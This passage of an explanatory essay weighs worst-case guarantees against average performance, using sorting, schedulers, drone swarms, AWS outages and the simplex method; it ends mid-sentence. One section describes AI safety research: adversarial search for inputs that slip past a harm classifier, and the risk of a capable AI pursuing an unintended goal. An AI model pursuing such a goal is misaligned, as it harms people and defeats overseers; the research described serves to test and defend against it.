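# Worst-case guarantees versus average performance in choosing algorithms for learned systems

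## Average performance, rare failures and worst cases

A worst-case guarantee is a proved limit on how badly an algorithm can do on any input within stated assumptions. Average performance is how well an algorithm does in expectation over a stated distribution of inputs. The two measures often favour different algorithms, and designers of data centres, databases or drone fleets must then choose between them. The algorithm with the guarantee tends to be a conventional one, in which a single controller applies rules that a person wrote. The alternative does better on most inputs but may fail, rarely and badly, in ways nobody can bound. It is often a neural network or another model fitted to data, or a system of many parts that each act on local information.

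The choice between worst-case guarantees and average performance is older than modern machine learning. Theoretical computer scientists have mostly analyzed the worst case, while machine-learning researchers mostly analyze the average, so as learned components have spread, both kinds of analysis have come to be used on the same systems.

### What each measure assumes

For almost any two algorithms, each beats the other on some inputs, so ranking them requires reducing each algorithm's results to one number (Roughgarden, 2020, *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*). Write cost(A, z) for the cost of algorithm A on input z. Worst-case analysis takes the maximum of cost(A, z) over all inputs z of a given size. Average-case analysis takes the mean of cost(A, z) when z is drawn from a probability distribution D, which the analyst must supply. A tail measure describes only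 the rare worst outcomes under D. The most common is a percentile. For example, a 99th-percentile response time of one second means that 99 responses in 100 take a second or less. Another is the mean over the worst 5% of cases, an example of what risk analysts call conditional value at risk.

Worst-case analysis needs no distribution D over inputs. It implicitly assumes what Roughgarden calls a "Murphy's Law" data model, in which an opponent studies the algorithm and then picks the input. This model suits security, where such opponents exist, but Roughgarden finds it "rather paranoid" elsewhere. Sometimes worst-case analysis cannot help choose between algorithms. For example, a computer's cache holds a few blocks of data in fast memory, and a policy determines which block to evict when a new one comes in. For every deterministic policy, there is a sequence of requests that all miss the cache,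 so plain worst-case analysis ranks these policies equal. Theorists get around this by comparing a policy with one that uses full knowledge of future requests, which gives the competitive ratio. Worst-case guarantees also depend on assumptions, though not about how often each input occurs. For instance, a limit on the number of steps becomes a limit in seconds only if the hardware maintains its speed.

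An average is useful only to the extent that D matches the inputs the algorithm will receive. Average performance can be much better than the worst case. For example, almost all pairs of graphs can be tested quickly to see whether they are the same graph with different labels, yet *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) lists no known algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every pair. Roughgarden points out in *Distributional Analysis* (2020) that a designer may overfit an algorithm to one distributional assumption. The algorithm then does well under D but poorly on the inputs it actually receives. Tail measures are even more sensitive to errors in D, because they depend on the part of D with the fewest observations.

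### Two schedulers

Suppose a data centre can use either of two schedulers, programs that assign incoming requests to servers. With scheduler A, every request takes 100 milliseconds (ms). With scheduler B, one request in 10,000 takes 60 seconds and the rest take 60 ms. B's mean is 0.9999 × 60 ms + 0.0001 × 60,000 ms, or about 66 ms, a third less than A's. B's 99th and 99.9th percentiles are both 60 ms, but its slowest requests take 600 times as long as A's.

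Whether A or B is better depends on what harm a slow request does besides the wait. Over 10,000 requests, users wait a total of 1,000 seconds under A and about 660 seconds under B, including the slow request. B is therefore better only if the slow request does less additional harm than about 340 seconds of ordinary delay. If the slow request holds up a weekly report, B is clearly better. If it makes a payment fail or leaves a machine tool without instructions for a minute, the harm outweighs the few hundredths of a second saved on each of the other requests.

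The comparison changes again when one task needs many requests. If each call has a chance w of being slow and a page waits for N calls, the chance that the page meets at least one slow call is 1 − (1 − w)^N, a formula used in *Tail Scale*, an essay on response times. For a page that makes 100 calls under B, this chance is about 1%. When the calls run one after another, B still has the better mean, about 6.6 seconds a page against A's 10. When they run in parallel and the page waits for the last one, pages take 100 ms under A and about 656 ms on average under B, so a component with the better average can make the whole system slower on average. B loses its advantage with as few as seven parallel calls.

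Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, described this effect from experience at Google. In their hypothetical service, a server usually responds in 10 ms, but one response in 100 takes more than a second. A request that needs 100 such servers in parallel then has a 63% chance of taking that long. If only one response in 10,000 is slow, as with B, almost one in five requests that need 2,000 servers is still slow. In a real service they measured, the 99th-percentile latency was 10 ms for a single call and 140 ms for all the calls behind a request. Waiting for the slowest 5% of calls accounted for half of the 140 ms.

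The formula assumes that slow calls are independent. If they share a cause, such as a congested network switch, they cluster, so fewer pages have a slow call but the affected pages have several. In one Google benchmark, engineers sent a second copy of any request that had waited 10 ms, which cut 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 ms to 74 ms with 2% more requests. This improvement didn't require a proof, but Dean and Barroso note that the method works only when the cause of the delay does not tend to affect both copies at once.

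This arithmetic depends on how often slow requests occur and how long they last, which a designer may not know. B's mean would equal A's if the rate of slow requests rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,500, or if each lasted 400 seconds instead of 60. B does have a worst-case bound of 60 seconds, though a bad one. The choice is harder between A and a scheduler that has performed like B so far but whose slowest request nobody can predict.

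### Quicksort, heapsort and introsort

Sorting is the textbook case because analysts know both the averages and the worst cases. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, moves smaller items to one side and larger items to the other, and repeats this on each side. If the splits are even, there are about log₂ n levels of about n steps each, so the total is proportional to n log n. If the pivot keeps landing near one end, the number of levels grows in proportion to n and the total in proportion to n². Lecture slides from Princeton University put the average at about 2n ln n comparisons and the worst case at about ½n². For n = 1,000,000, that is 28 million comparisons on average and 500 billion in the worst case, roughly 18,000 times as many. The slides give 0.6 seconds for an ordinary quicksort of a million items on a home computer. They give 2.8 hours for insertion sort, whose running time grows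 as n², so a worst-case quicksort would take about as long.

Heapsort avoids the problem by arranging the items in a heap, a tree in which no item is larger than its parent, and repeatedly removing the largest item. Each removal takes at most a number of steps proportional to log n, so the n log n bound holds for every starting order. However, heapsort takes 2 to 5 times longer than quicksort on most inputs, according to Musser's *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms* (1997).

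According to teaching notes from the University of Auckland, most commercial applications would use quicksort and tolerate an occasional long run. The notes warn against quicksort where an application needs a guaranteed response time, unless the designer budgets for n² steps. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Generic Algorithms* explains that the C++ standard library similarly permitted quadratic worst cases where a known algorithm was much faster on average and bad inputs were rare.

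How rarely an algorithm hits its worst case depends on the distribution of inputs. Good versions of quicksort use the median of the first, middle and last items as the pivot, which works well on lists that are already sorted. Musser describes an order that makes even this version slow, a "median-of-3 killer", on which each of n/4 successive splits removes only two items. Such orders almost never occur among random shuffles, but a short program can generate one, and real data often comes from short programs. Quicksort's average time is excellent over random shuffles, but it is proportional to n² under a "universal" distribution, which gives extra weight to orders that short programs can produce.

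Musser's solution, introsort, runs quicksort but counts the levels of splitting. When the count reaches 2⌊log₂ n⌋, which is 38 for a million items, heapsort takes over the unfinished piece. The limit caps the splitting work at a multiple of n log n, and heapsort can add only another such multiple. Musser counted the total operations of each algorithm, here in millions:

| | 1,024,000 items, random order | 64,000 items, killer order |
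|---|---|---|
| Quicksort | 145.3 | 2,311.9 |
| Heapsort | 616.5 | 31.5 |
| Introsort | 144.9 | 38.0 |

On a killer list of 100,000 items, introsort switched to heapsort after 32 splits and finished in 0.83 seconds on a workstation of the time, while the library's existing quicksort took 172 seconds. Adding the switch roughly doubles the size of the code, and introsort is about 20% slower than heapsort on the killer order above. Musser also constructs lists on which the switch comes too early and quicksort would have been faster. These drawbacks are small, and Silicon Graphics and then the GNU project put introsort into their C++ libraries. The method works this well because the depth of splitting gives an early and unmistakable sign of trouble, and because heapsort can start from wherever quicksort left off. A learned controller may have neither such a sign nor a fallback that can take over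 partway through.

### Three distinctions that the usual preference runs together

Drone swarms show where the usual preference for guarantees comes from. In *Drone swarms* (2026), Vásárhelyi, who researches decentralised flocking and heads a drone-show company, distinguishes two ways to control a swarm. Under centralised control, a ground station uses information about the whole fleet to specify every drone's exact actions. Under decentralised control, each drone decides for itself, using its own estimate of its surroundings and neighbours. The resulting pattern is emergent behaviour, which arises from local interactions and is not contained in any single drone's program. Vásárhelyi finds such behaviour much harder to guarantee formally, and observes that operators control the largest real swarms centrally.

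Centralised versus decentralised, conventional versus learned, and bounded versus unbounded are three separate distinctions, though cases like this make them easy to conflate. Whether a system is centralised depends on who decides and with what information. A component is conventional if its behaviour comes from a person's explicit rules, and learned if a training procedure fitted it to data. It is bounded if someone has proved a useful limit on its worst outcome. Neither side of these distinctions reliably performs better on average. In swarm robotics, for instance, Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note that centralised behaviours are often faster and more efficient than decentralised ones.

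A decentralised algorithm can be proved correct. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, Dijkstra (1974) considered a ring of machines that must take turns, so that exactly one at a time has the right to act. In the simplest of his three solutions, each machine stores a number from 0 to K − 1, where K is at least the number of machines, and reads only its left neighbour's number. One special machine may act when its number equals its neighbour's, and it then adds one to its own number, going back to 0 after K − 1. Every other machine may act when its number differs from its neighbour's, and it then copies its neighbour's number.

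Suppose a fault scrambles the ring and several machines have the right to act at once. Only the special machine can introduce new numbers, because the others only copy, and there are too few others to hold all K values at once. The special machine therefore eventually reaches a number that no other machine holds. It cannot act again until that number has travelled all the way round, and by then all the machines agree and only one of them may act. The single circulating turn is emergent behaviour with a guarantee. Karine Altisen, Pierre Corbineau and Stéphane Devismes have since established the exact worst case with a computer-checked proof in a library called PADEC. For n machines, with n at least 4, recovery takes at most (3n² − 5n − 2)/2 steps, whatever order the machines act in. For six machines the limit is 38, and PADEC includes a method for constructing a run that reaches it.

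Servers that can answer users without consulting one another during a network failure also skip the consultation when the network is working. *Worst-Case Distributed Systems Design* (2015) argues that this decentralisation makes them faster on average as well as safer in the worst case.

Learned query optimisers are the reverse example, centralised and without a guarantee. A query optimiser is a single program within a database that sees the whole query and chooses how to carry it out, for instance in which order to combine tables. In a learned optimiser, a model trained on past queries makes or guides that choice. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (Tian, 2025), a review from Microsoft, reports that companies hesitate to deploy such models, partly because performance may drop when the workload shifts away from the training data. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026) still lists slowdowns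 on some queries as an obstacle to adoption.

The conventional optimiser can also perform badly, though. It estimates costs from assumptions that often fail, such as that the conditions in a query are statistically independent, and Tian cites tests in which every database system routinely made large errors in estimating the size of intermediate results. Developers therefore now aim to avoid really bad plans rather than to find the best one. Microsoft's SQL Server, for example, can return to the last plan known to work well when it detects a slowdown. So when a learned system is compared with its conventional baseline, the existing algorithm it would replace, the baseline may have no worst-case guarantee either.

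### Four positions and four questions

Engineers and theorists have taken four broad positions on the choice. Some prefer the guarantee, and usually a central controller that makes behaviour easier to predict and certify. Others choose the better average and weigh rare failures against everyday gains. Some theorists use learned predictions but design the algorithm to limit how much a wrong prediction can worsen its performance. Control engineers similarly let a learned controller run the system, with a monitor that can switch to a simpler, verified fallback, much as introsort switches to heapsort.

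Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether decentralised systems are harder to bound, which determines how far a demand for guarantees is also a demand for central control. The second is whether anyone can verify a learned component directly, which determines how often a designer needs a fallback. The third, which matters to every position, is how much average performance a guarantee sacrifices. Many designers will refuse heapsort's slowdown by a factor of 2 to 5, but hardly anyone would refuse introsort's much smaller one. The fourth is whether measured failure rates can substitute for proof. If they can, a designer may accept scheduler B on its record, provided that the record is long enough to contain failures as rare as one in 10,000 and that future requests resemble past ones.

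## The case for predictable central control

People who prefer guarantees and central control often argue from experience of running large systems, and Gábor Vásárhelyi has run both centralised and decentralised ones. His research group flew decentralised flocks of 50 to 100 quadcopters outdoors and simulated flocks of up to 5,000. In *Drone swarms* he recalls that they "blindly believed" decentralisation was the only future for them. The group founded a company in 2015, but demand for large autonomous swarms never really developed. Customers wanted drone shows, in which as many drones as possible fly an exact choreography at the lowest cost, and the company now develops software for running them.

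### Why the largest drone swarms are centrally controlled

In a drone show, each drone follows its own path, fixed in space and time. Operators can check that it keeps to the path, and they can fly the same mission again, which filming, surveying and inspection often require. Engineers and certifying authorities have a single control logic to analyze and test. When something goes wrong, it is easier to find out why and who was responsible. The drones can also be simple and therefore cheap, because they don't need to communicate with each other or make complex decisions. A planner that sees the whole fleet can optimize routes and energy use across it, while the behavior of drones with local information is only "locally rational". In Vásárhelyi's business, then, central control tends to improve both predictability and average performance.

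The operator of a decentralised swarm specifies what the drones should do, and the drones, which are interchangeable, settle their flight plans among themselves in the air. Each one must also deal with its own emergencies. Vásárhelyi thinks operators underestimate how much onboard logic this takes, because a human pilot corrects a wrong altitude or avoids an obstacle almost without noticing. Drones usually broadcast messages without acknowledgements, so each has to infer whether its neighbours received them. He also finds scaling one of the hardest problems in practice, contrary to the common claim that decentralised swarms scale easily, because many local interactions can produce chaotic behaviour. Centrally controlled fleets of several thousand drones already fly with centimetre-level navigation.

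Drone shows, however, are close to an ideal case for central control, because the designers know the choreography in advance and the drones stay within range of the ground station. Vásárhelyi would still decentralise last-minute collision avoidance, the resolution of local conflicts, tasks in which drones must adapt to one another, and the first processing of sensor data. He would keep as much of the rest as possible under deterministic central control. Habit also partly explains the weak demand for autonomous swarms, since drone users have always thought of the drone as a device fully under their control.

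### Systems that coordinate only sometimes

Cloud engineers have come to a similar preference for predictability in a different way. In *Some risks of coordinating only sometimes* (2019), Marc Brooker, an engineer at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the usual cloud design as small clusters of one to nine machines. Machines coordinate within a cluster, but clusters avoid coordinating with each other, which makes the system fast and easy to enlarge. Clusters still have to coordinate occasionally, such as when many machines fail at once.

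Single machines fail all the time in a large system, so the code that handles these failures runs constantly. A power cut or software bug that takes out thousands of machines is rare. When one happens, all the surviving machines may contact a central controller at once and send it thousands of times its usual traffic. Nobody has tested the controller under that load at the system's current size. Recovery also takes capacity, and spare capacity that sits idle for years is an obvious target for savings. Without it, a system can become too overloaded to add the machines that would relieve the overload. Brooker describes many such systems as bistable, meaning that they can stay in either a normal state or an overloaded one.

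DynamoDB, a cloud database run by AWS, became stuck in an overloaded state on September 20, 2015. It spreads each customer's tables over many storage servers, and a central metadata service records which server holds which part. The servers regularly request their assignments from this service and stop serving customers if the response arrives too late. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* explains that a new feature had made some assignments much longer, so response times were already close to the limit. After a brief network fault at 2:19 a.m., many servers requested their assignments at once. The responses arrived too late, so the servers stopped serving customers and retried, and the retries kept the metadata service slow. Healthy servers then began to miss the time limit on their own routine checks and stopped serving customers too.

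Within 18 minutes the error rate was far above anything in the previous three years, and it settled at about 55%. Engineers could not add capacity because the overloaded metadata service could not process the commands for adding it. They eventually paused all requests to the service, and the database recovered at 7:10 a.m., nearly five hours after a brief fault. AWS then planned to make the service less central by dividing it into many instances, each serving only some of the storage servers.

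### How a good cache stores up trouble

A second example from DynamoDB shows how better average performance can make the worst case worse. When a customer's request arrives, a machine called a request router has to find which storage server holds the data. Routers originally cached this information locally. Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) report in *Amazon DynamoDB* that the cache had the answer about 99.75% of the time, so only about one request in 400 needed a lookup in the metadata service.

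Brooker (2022) calculates in *The DynamoDB paper* that if every cache is empty, the load on the metadata service rises by a factor of 100 / 0.25 = 400, because every request needs a lookup instead of only 0.25% of them. At a million requests per second, lookups rise from 2,500 to a million per second. More generally, emptying a cache that can answer a fraction h of requests multiplies the load by 1/(1 − h). This factor is 100 for a 99% hit rate and 1,000 for 99.9%, so improving the cache increases the possible jump.

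If just one router in 100 starts with an empty cache and traffic is spread evenly, about 1.25% of requests need a lookup, five times the usual share. Elhemali and colleagues saw this kind of effect when they added routers. Traffic to the metadata service would occasionally spike "up to 75 percent", and the system could become unstable.

The DynamoDB team replaced the arrangement with MemDS, a store that keeps the metadata in memory on many machines. Routers still answer from their caches, which saves customers time, but each time a router finds an answer in its cache, it also requests a fresh copy from MemDS in the background. MemDS therefore receives the same traffic whether the caches are full or empty, so the caches no longer reduce the capacity the company needs. At the old hit rate, MemDS handles about 400 times as many lookups on a normal day as it would with ordinary caches.

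Elhemali and colleagues conclude that designing for predictability over absolute efficiency makes systems more stable. A cache may speed up a system, but it shouldn't hide work that the system would have to do without it. They add that consistent response times often matter more to customers than a low median, since one slow call can hold up a whole page.

DynamoDB also moved the enforcement of traffic limits from the individual partitions of a table to a central service. Customers pay for a certain rate of reads and writes, and at first each partition enforced its own share of the limit. For example, a table with a limit of 3,200 writes per second might have four partitions limited to 800 each. If most of the traffic went to one partition, the database rejected requests even though the table as a whole was below its limit. The first fix shifted capacity to busy partitions and eliminated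 over 99.99% of the rejections caused by uneven traffic, but it acted only after some requests had failed.

The team then introduced a central service that tracks each table's total use and issues tokens to routers. The routers use tokens as they admit requests and replenish them every few seconds. Any server in this service can stop and restart without disturbing the database, and partitions keep local limits as a second safeguard. The central service has the information that the partitions lacked, and the routers can keep admitting or rejecting requests between its updates.

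### Constant work

MemDS is an example of what AWS engineers call constant work. A constant-work system performs the same operations in all conditions, and if its work varies at all, it does less when load or stress increases. In *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, MacCárthaigh compares such a system to a large coffee urn, which keeps hundreds of cups warm whether three people come or a hundred.

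His main example is Route 53, Amazon's service for DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Route 53 has to stop directing users to servers that have failed, so a fleet of machines checks servers every few seconds. A checker that can handle 10,000 checks always sends 10,000 results, even if customers have set up only ten. The other 9,990 are dummies. Other machines combine the results into a table of fixed size and send it to the DNS servers every few seconds. When a query comes in, the DNS server looks up the health of every possible answer, even if the first one is fine.

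Under constant work, a power cut at a data centre changes the contents of the table but not the amount of work. The more obvious design, which sends an update only when a server's health changes, would take little work on most days. But a power cut could change tens of thousands of health-check results at once and require millions of DNS updates, just when customers most need them quickly.

Constant work also repairs some errors automatically. Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, reload their entire configuration file every few seconds even if nothing has changed. If a network fault cuts a file short, the next one replaces it. A system that sends only changes needs extra logic to detect a lost update and send it again.

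The drawback is that the system always does as much work as it would at its busiest moment. Brooker says constant coordination takes a lot of work, much of it wasted, but is worth it for resilience. MacCárthaigh considers the extra work negligible for health checks and configuration files, where sending 10,000 small results takes little more work than sending one. But a website that needs 100 web servers at its peak and 50 for half the day would waste a quarter of its server time by keeping all 100 running, so he would let the number rise and fall. Because the number changes every day, engineers get regular chances to find faults in the scaling process.

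Neither engineer offers a proof, and constant work holds only up to the capacity the designers chose. AWS therefore tests how much each group of health checkers can sustain and adds another group before reaching that limit. Two other methods that Brooker recommends reduce the role of the centre. One is to restrict how far any part can communicate, so that a failure stays local. The other is "static stability", in which parts keep using the last information they received when they cannot reach the rest of the system. Brooker argues for systems that behave the same way in bad conditions as in good ones, and a central controller is only sometimes the way to achieve this.

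### When a failure is irreversible

Guarantees matter more when nobody can reverse the damage than they do in an outage, after which most customers can try again. The philosopher Amanda Askell makes the general argument in her essay *When robustly tolerable beats precariously optimal*. Something is robustly tolerable if it performs adequately in a wide range of circumstances, including unexpectedly bad ones. Something is precariously optimal if it does very well in the right circumstances but very badly outside them. Askell argues that when failure would be bad enough, the robustly tolerable option is better, even if it performs somewhat less well.

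When a failure is permanent, average daily earnings can be a misleading measure because they leave out what is lost after the failure. Suppose system A earns $100 a day and has a one in 10,000 chance each day of failing for good, while system B earns $110 and has a one in 1,000 chance. B earns 10% more each day it runs, and it has about a 69% chance of getting through its first year without failing. But a system with a daily failure chance of p lasts 1/p days on average, so A earns an average of about $1,000,000 over its lifetime and B only about $110,000.

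Someone who knew both failure rates could prefer A without a guarantee, by averaging over lifetimes instead of days. Insisting on a proved bound is justified only if nobody knows B's failure rate well enough, or if the loss is too large to weigh against ordinary gains. AI safety researchers often believe both about future AI systems.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that good average performance on training data would not be enough for powerful machine-learning systems, because one catastrophic failure might quickly do irreversible damage. He thought such systems should never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. In particular, he wanted to rule out failures in which a system stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He accepted that a system will sometimes perform poorly because a new situation confuses it, which he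 thought was neither necessary nor possible to rule out. To prevent the catastrophic failures, he suggested three approaches: searching for inputs that cause them and training on those inputs, proving that no such inputs exist, and examining the model's internal workings.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research tested adversarial training in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They had a language model continue short stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character is injured, treating each injury that got through as a catastrophe. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team trained it on what they found. Afterwards, the time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a special tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

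This made deliberate attacks harder but did not eliminate failures. On ordinary stories, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Most of this reliability came from a very strict threshold, which blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. Human raters found the stories about as good as before, but the generator had to produce more text because the filter rejected 50–60% of proposed continuations.

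A search for failures may miss some, so researchers have tried to estimate how likely a bad output is, even when it is too rare to appear in ordinary testing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two methods on small language models. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal values. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search did best. If such estimates were good enough, a developer could train a model to have a very small estimated probability of catastrophe, which is the plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

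Newer work deals with larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing the event even once. The method alters the model so that harmful outputs become more common, samples from the altered version, and then corrects for the alteration. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 would still happen often in a model that answers billions of queries a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Both methods produce estimates, which can be wrong, and neither proves a limit on what a model may do.

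Christiano returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center, which seeks explanations of how neural networks work that are good enough to predict when they will fail. In *Returning to ARC* he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that the center achieves its most ambitious goals in time. The reasons for wanting a worst-case guarantee for advanced AI are as strong as they were in his original argument eight years earlier, but nobody can supply one. That argument also doesn't address central control. A single AI system directing everything would be a form of central control, and its failure could be the hardest to reverse.

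### The single point of failure: AWS in October 2025

The main objection to central control is that the whole system stops if the central controller fails. Vásárhelyi accepts that this can happen, but replies that engineers can build redundancy into centralised systems too. DynamoDB's address system had this kind of redundancy but still failed on October 19, 2025, in AWS's Northern Virginia data-centre region.

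AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* describes a Planner that regularly produced one plan for the whole Region, listing the addresses at which customers could reach the database. Three Enactors, working independently in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect through Route 53. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the one in force.

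That night one Enactor passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began deleting much older plans. At that moment the first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted this old plan, and with it every address for the database in the Region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

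The outage from the missing addresses supports the critics of central control. Because one record was empty, new connections could not reach the database from 11:48 p.m. until the addresses came back between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m. AWS used a single regional plan because it made capacity easier to manage. That simplicity is an argument for central planning, but using one plan also spread the error to everyone.

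The cause of the failure is better evidence for central control. Each Enactor followed its rules, but they acted independently on outdated information and interfered with each other by bad luck. AWS had three Enactors for resilience. A single one could not have raced against itself, though it would have been another single point of failure. The more direct lesson is that the first Enactor should have repeated its check as it wrote the old plan, which would have stopped the plan from going through. The system also lacked the self-repair that MacCárthaigh values in constant work, since one bad state blocked every later update.

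Most of the disruption came after the database had recovered. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, has a manager that depends on DynamoDB to maintain a lease with each physical machine. Leases expired during the outage, and when the manager tried to renew them all at once, the work took so long that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the manager, which had renewed its leases by 5:28 a.m. This is the second stable state that Brooker described six years earlier. It supports his case for predictable workloads, but it was also a failure of a management system that a large fleet depended on.

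A backlog of network settings then disrupted a load-balancing service. Its health checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready, so the results switched between failure and success. The automatic response took healthy capacity out of service, and connection errors fell only after engineers turned that response off at 9:36 a.m. A mechanism that switches to a backup can therefore cause harm when its monitor is wrong. AWS responded by limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a case, which is a simple worst-case bound.

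The parts that kept working mostly support the case for decentralisation. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout because they did not need the manager to keep going. Customers who kept copies of their tables in other Regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. But the Regions were not fully separate. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not use one kind of login in any Region because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia.

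The last affected services in AWS's main timeline recovered at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after the first error. Central planning and conventional rules had not usefully limited the damage. Elhemali and colleagues had described how DynamoDB's engineers use formal methods, which check a precise description of a system for errors, on the protocol that keeps copies of data consistent. Those checks can rule out certain ways of losing data, but they don't protect against a race condition in the software that publishes the database's address.

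## The case for the better average

A guarantee helps a designer only if it is relevant to the inputs the system will receive. People who choose by typical performance argue that many aren't, either because they concern inputs that rarely occur or because the proofs behind them are crude. They can also cite gains that companies have measured on very large systems. Their oldest evidence comes from linear programming.

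### A fast algorithm with an exponential worst case

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. For example, a refinery might look for the cheapest mix of crude oils that yields enough petrol and diesel. With d quantities to choose, the limits enclose a region in d dimensions with flat sides and sharp corners, and one of the corners is a best solution. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at a corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better.

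In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a distorted cube on which the simplex method, using Dantzig's original rule for choosing edges, visits every corner. A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so a problem of this kind with 50 quantities and 100 limits takes about 1.1 quadrillion steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second. On ordinary problems of the same size, the simplex method typically finishes within a few hundred steps.

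A designer who went by worst-case bounds would have replaced the simplex method in 1979. That year Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, solves every linear program in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the input size. In practice the ellipsoid method was far slower than the simplex method. Interior-point methods, which followed in the 1980s, have a polynomial bound and are also fast, so a guarantee need not make an algorithm slow. But as Kafer (2025) points out in *Solving 0/1 Linear Programs in Strongly Polynomial Time with Simplex*, the simplex method is still one of the most widely used algorithms because it is fast in practice.

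Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, explains part of the gap between theory and practice. An opponent picks the worst input x, as in worst-case analysis, but random noise then changes the numbers in it slightly. The smoothed cost of an algorithm A is

max over x of E[cost(A, x + σr)],

where r is the noise, σ sets its size and E is the average over the noise. If σ is zero, this is the ordinary worst case. As σ grows, the opponent's choice matters less and the measure comes closer to an average over random inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed number of steps is at most a polynomial in the number of quantities, the number of limits and 1/σ. So even an opponent who knows the algorithm cannot find a region of inputs that are all slow. The slow ones depend on exact numbers, and small errors in prices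 or demand forecasts are usually enough to avoid them.

The explanation is incomplete because real linear programs don't look like noisy ones. Most of their coefficients are exactly zero, since each constraint involves only a few of the variables, and random noise would replace those zeros with small numbers. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher at the French research organisation CNRS, writes in *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (2026) that the simplex method is much faster than theorists can explain. Huiberts and colleagues took their assumptions from the user manuals of linear-programming software, rather than assuming random noise, and used them to prove new bounds on the running time.

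### The linear-programming results of November 2026

On Klee and Minty's cube, the simplex method is slow because it takes a needlessly long route. No two corners of a 50-dimensional cube are more than 50 edges apart, so a better rule for choosing edges might finish in 50 steps. In the early days of linear programming, Warren Hirsch conjectured that with n limits and d quantities, any corner can be reached from any other in at most n − d edges. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) remarks that this would elegantly explain why the simplex method rarely needs many steps. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. Mathematicians then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which replaces n − d with some polynomial in n and d.

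On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof, found by AI, of this weaker conjecture, which an online collaboration led by the mathematician Gil Kalai had tried to settle in 2010. Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) reports that the counterexamples include d-dimensional shapes with only 2d sides, as many as a d-dimensional cube has. The distance between their farthest corners grows faster than any polynomial in d. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, a blog post from the same week, adds that the routes remain too long even if each step may jump between any two corners of the same low-dimensional face. Therefore, no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method run in polynomial time as long as the method visits only exact corners.

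Huiberts nevertheless thinks the result has limited practical relevance. The smallest counterexample, according to an AI model that Huiberts consulted, has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. More importantly, real solvers don't walk between exact corners. They use rounded arithmetic and many special tricks, such as shifting the limits or the costs slightly. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods that shift the limits run in polynomial time. The disproof shows that the textbook method can't, so this trick, which programmers had used for decades because it worked, provably speeds up the method.

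OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Khachiyan's bound for the ellipsoid method is only weakly polynomial, because it depends on L, the number of bits needed to write the problem down. Writing the same limits with more digits may increase the number of arithmetic operations as well as the time each one takes. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the bound on the number of operations depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. The new algorithm settles a central question about linear programming, but it may still be slow on ordinary problems, as the ellipsoid method was. A company that insisted on a polynomial bound would have gone without linear programming from 1947 to 1979, or until 2026 if it had insisted on a strongly polynomial one.

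### Published bounds that are far too high

The simplex method does reach its worst case on some inputs, though rarely. Some other algorithms may never perform as badly as their published worst cases. An algorithm's exact worst case is often too hard to find, so researchers prove an upper limit instead, and each approximation in the proof can push that limit further above the true worst case.

Meunier and Hendrickx (2025), in *Several Performance Bounds on Decentralized Online Optimization are Highly Conservative*, measured this excess for three algorithms. In their problem, several agents, such as sensors tracking a target, make decisions over many rounds without a central controller. In each round, every agent chooses a point and then receives a loss function, which assigns a loss to each possible choice. The agents exchange information with their neighbours and adjust their next choices.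 An agent's regret is the total loss of its choices, under all agents' loss functions, minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Dividing regret by its largest possible value gives a value of at most 1.

The simplest of the algorithms, DAOL, is a decentralised form of gradient descent, in which each agent averages its neighbours' estimates and then moves in the direction that reduces its own loss. The published bound on its regret, on this scale, is

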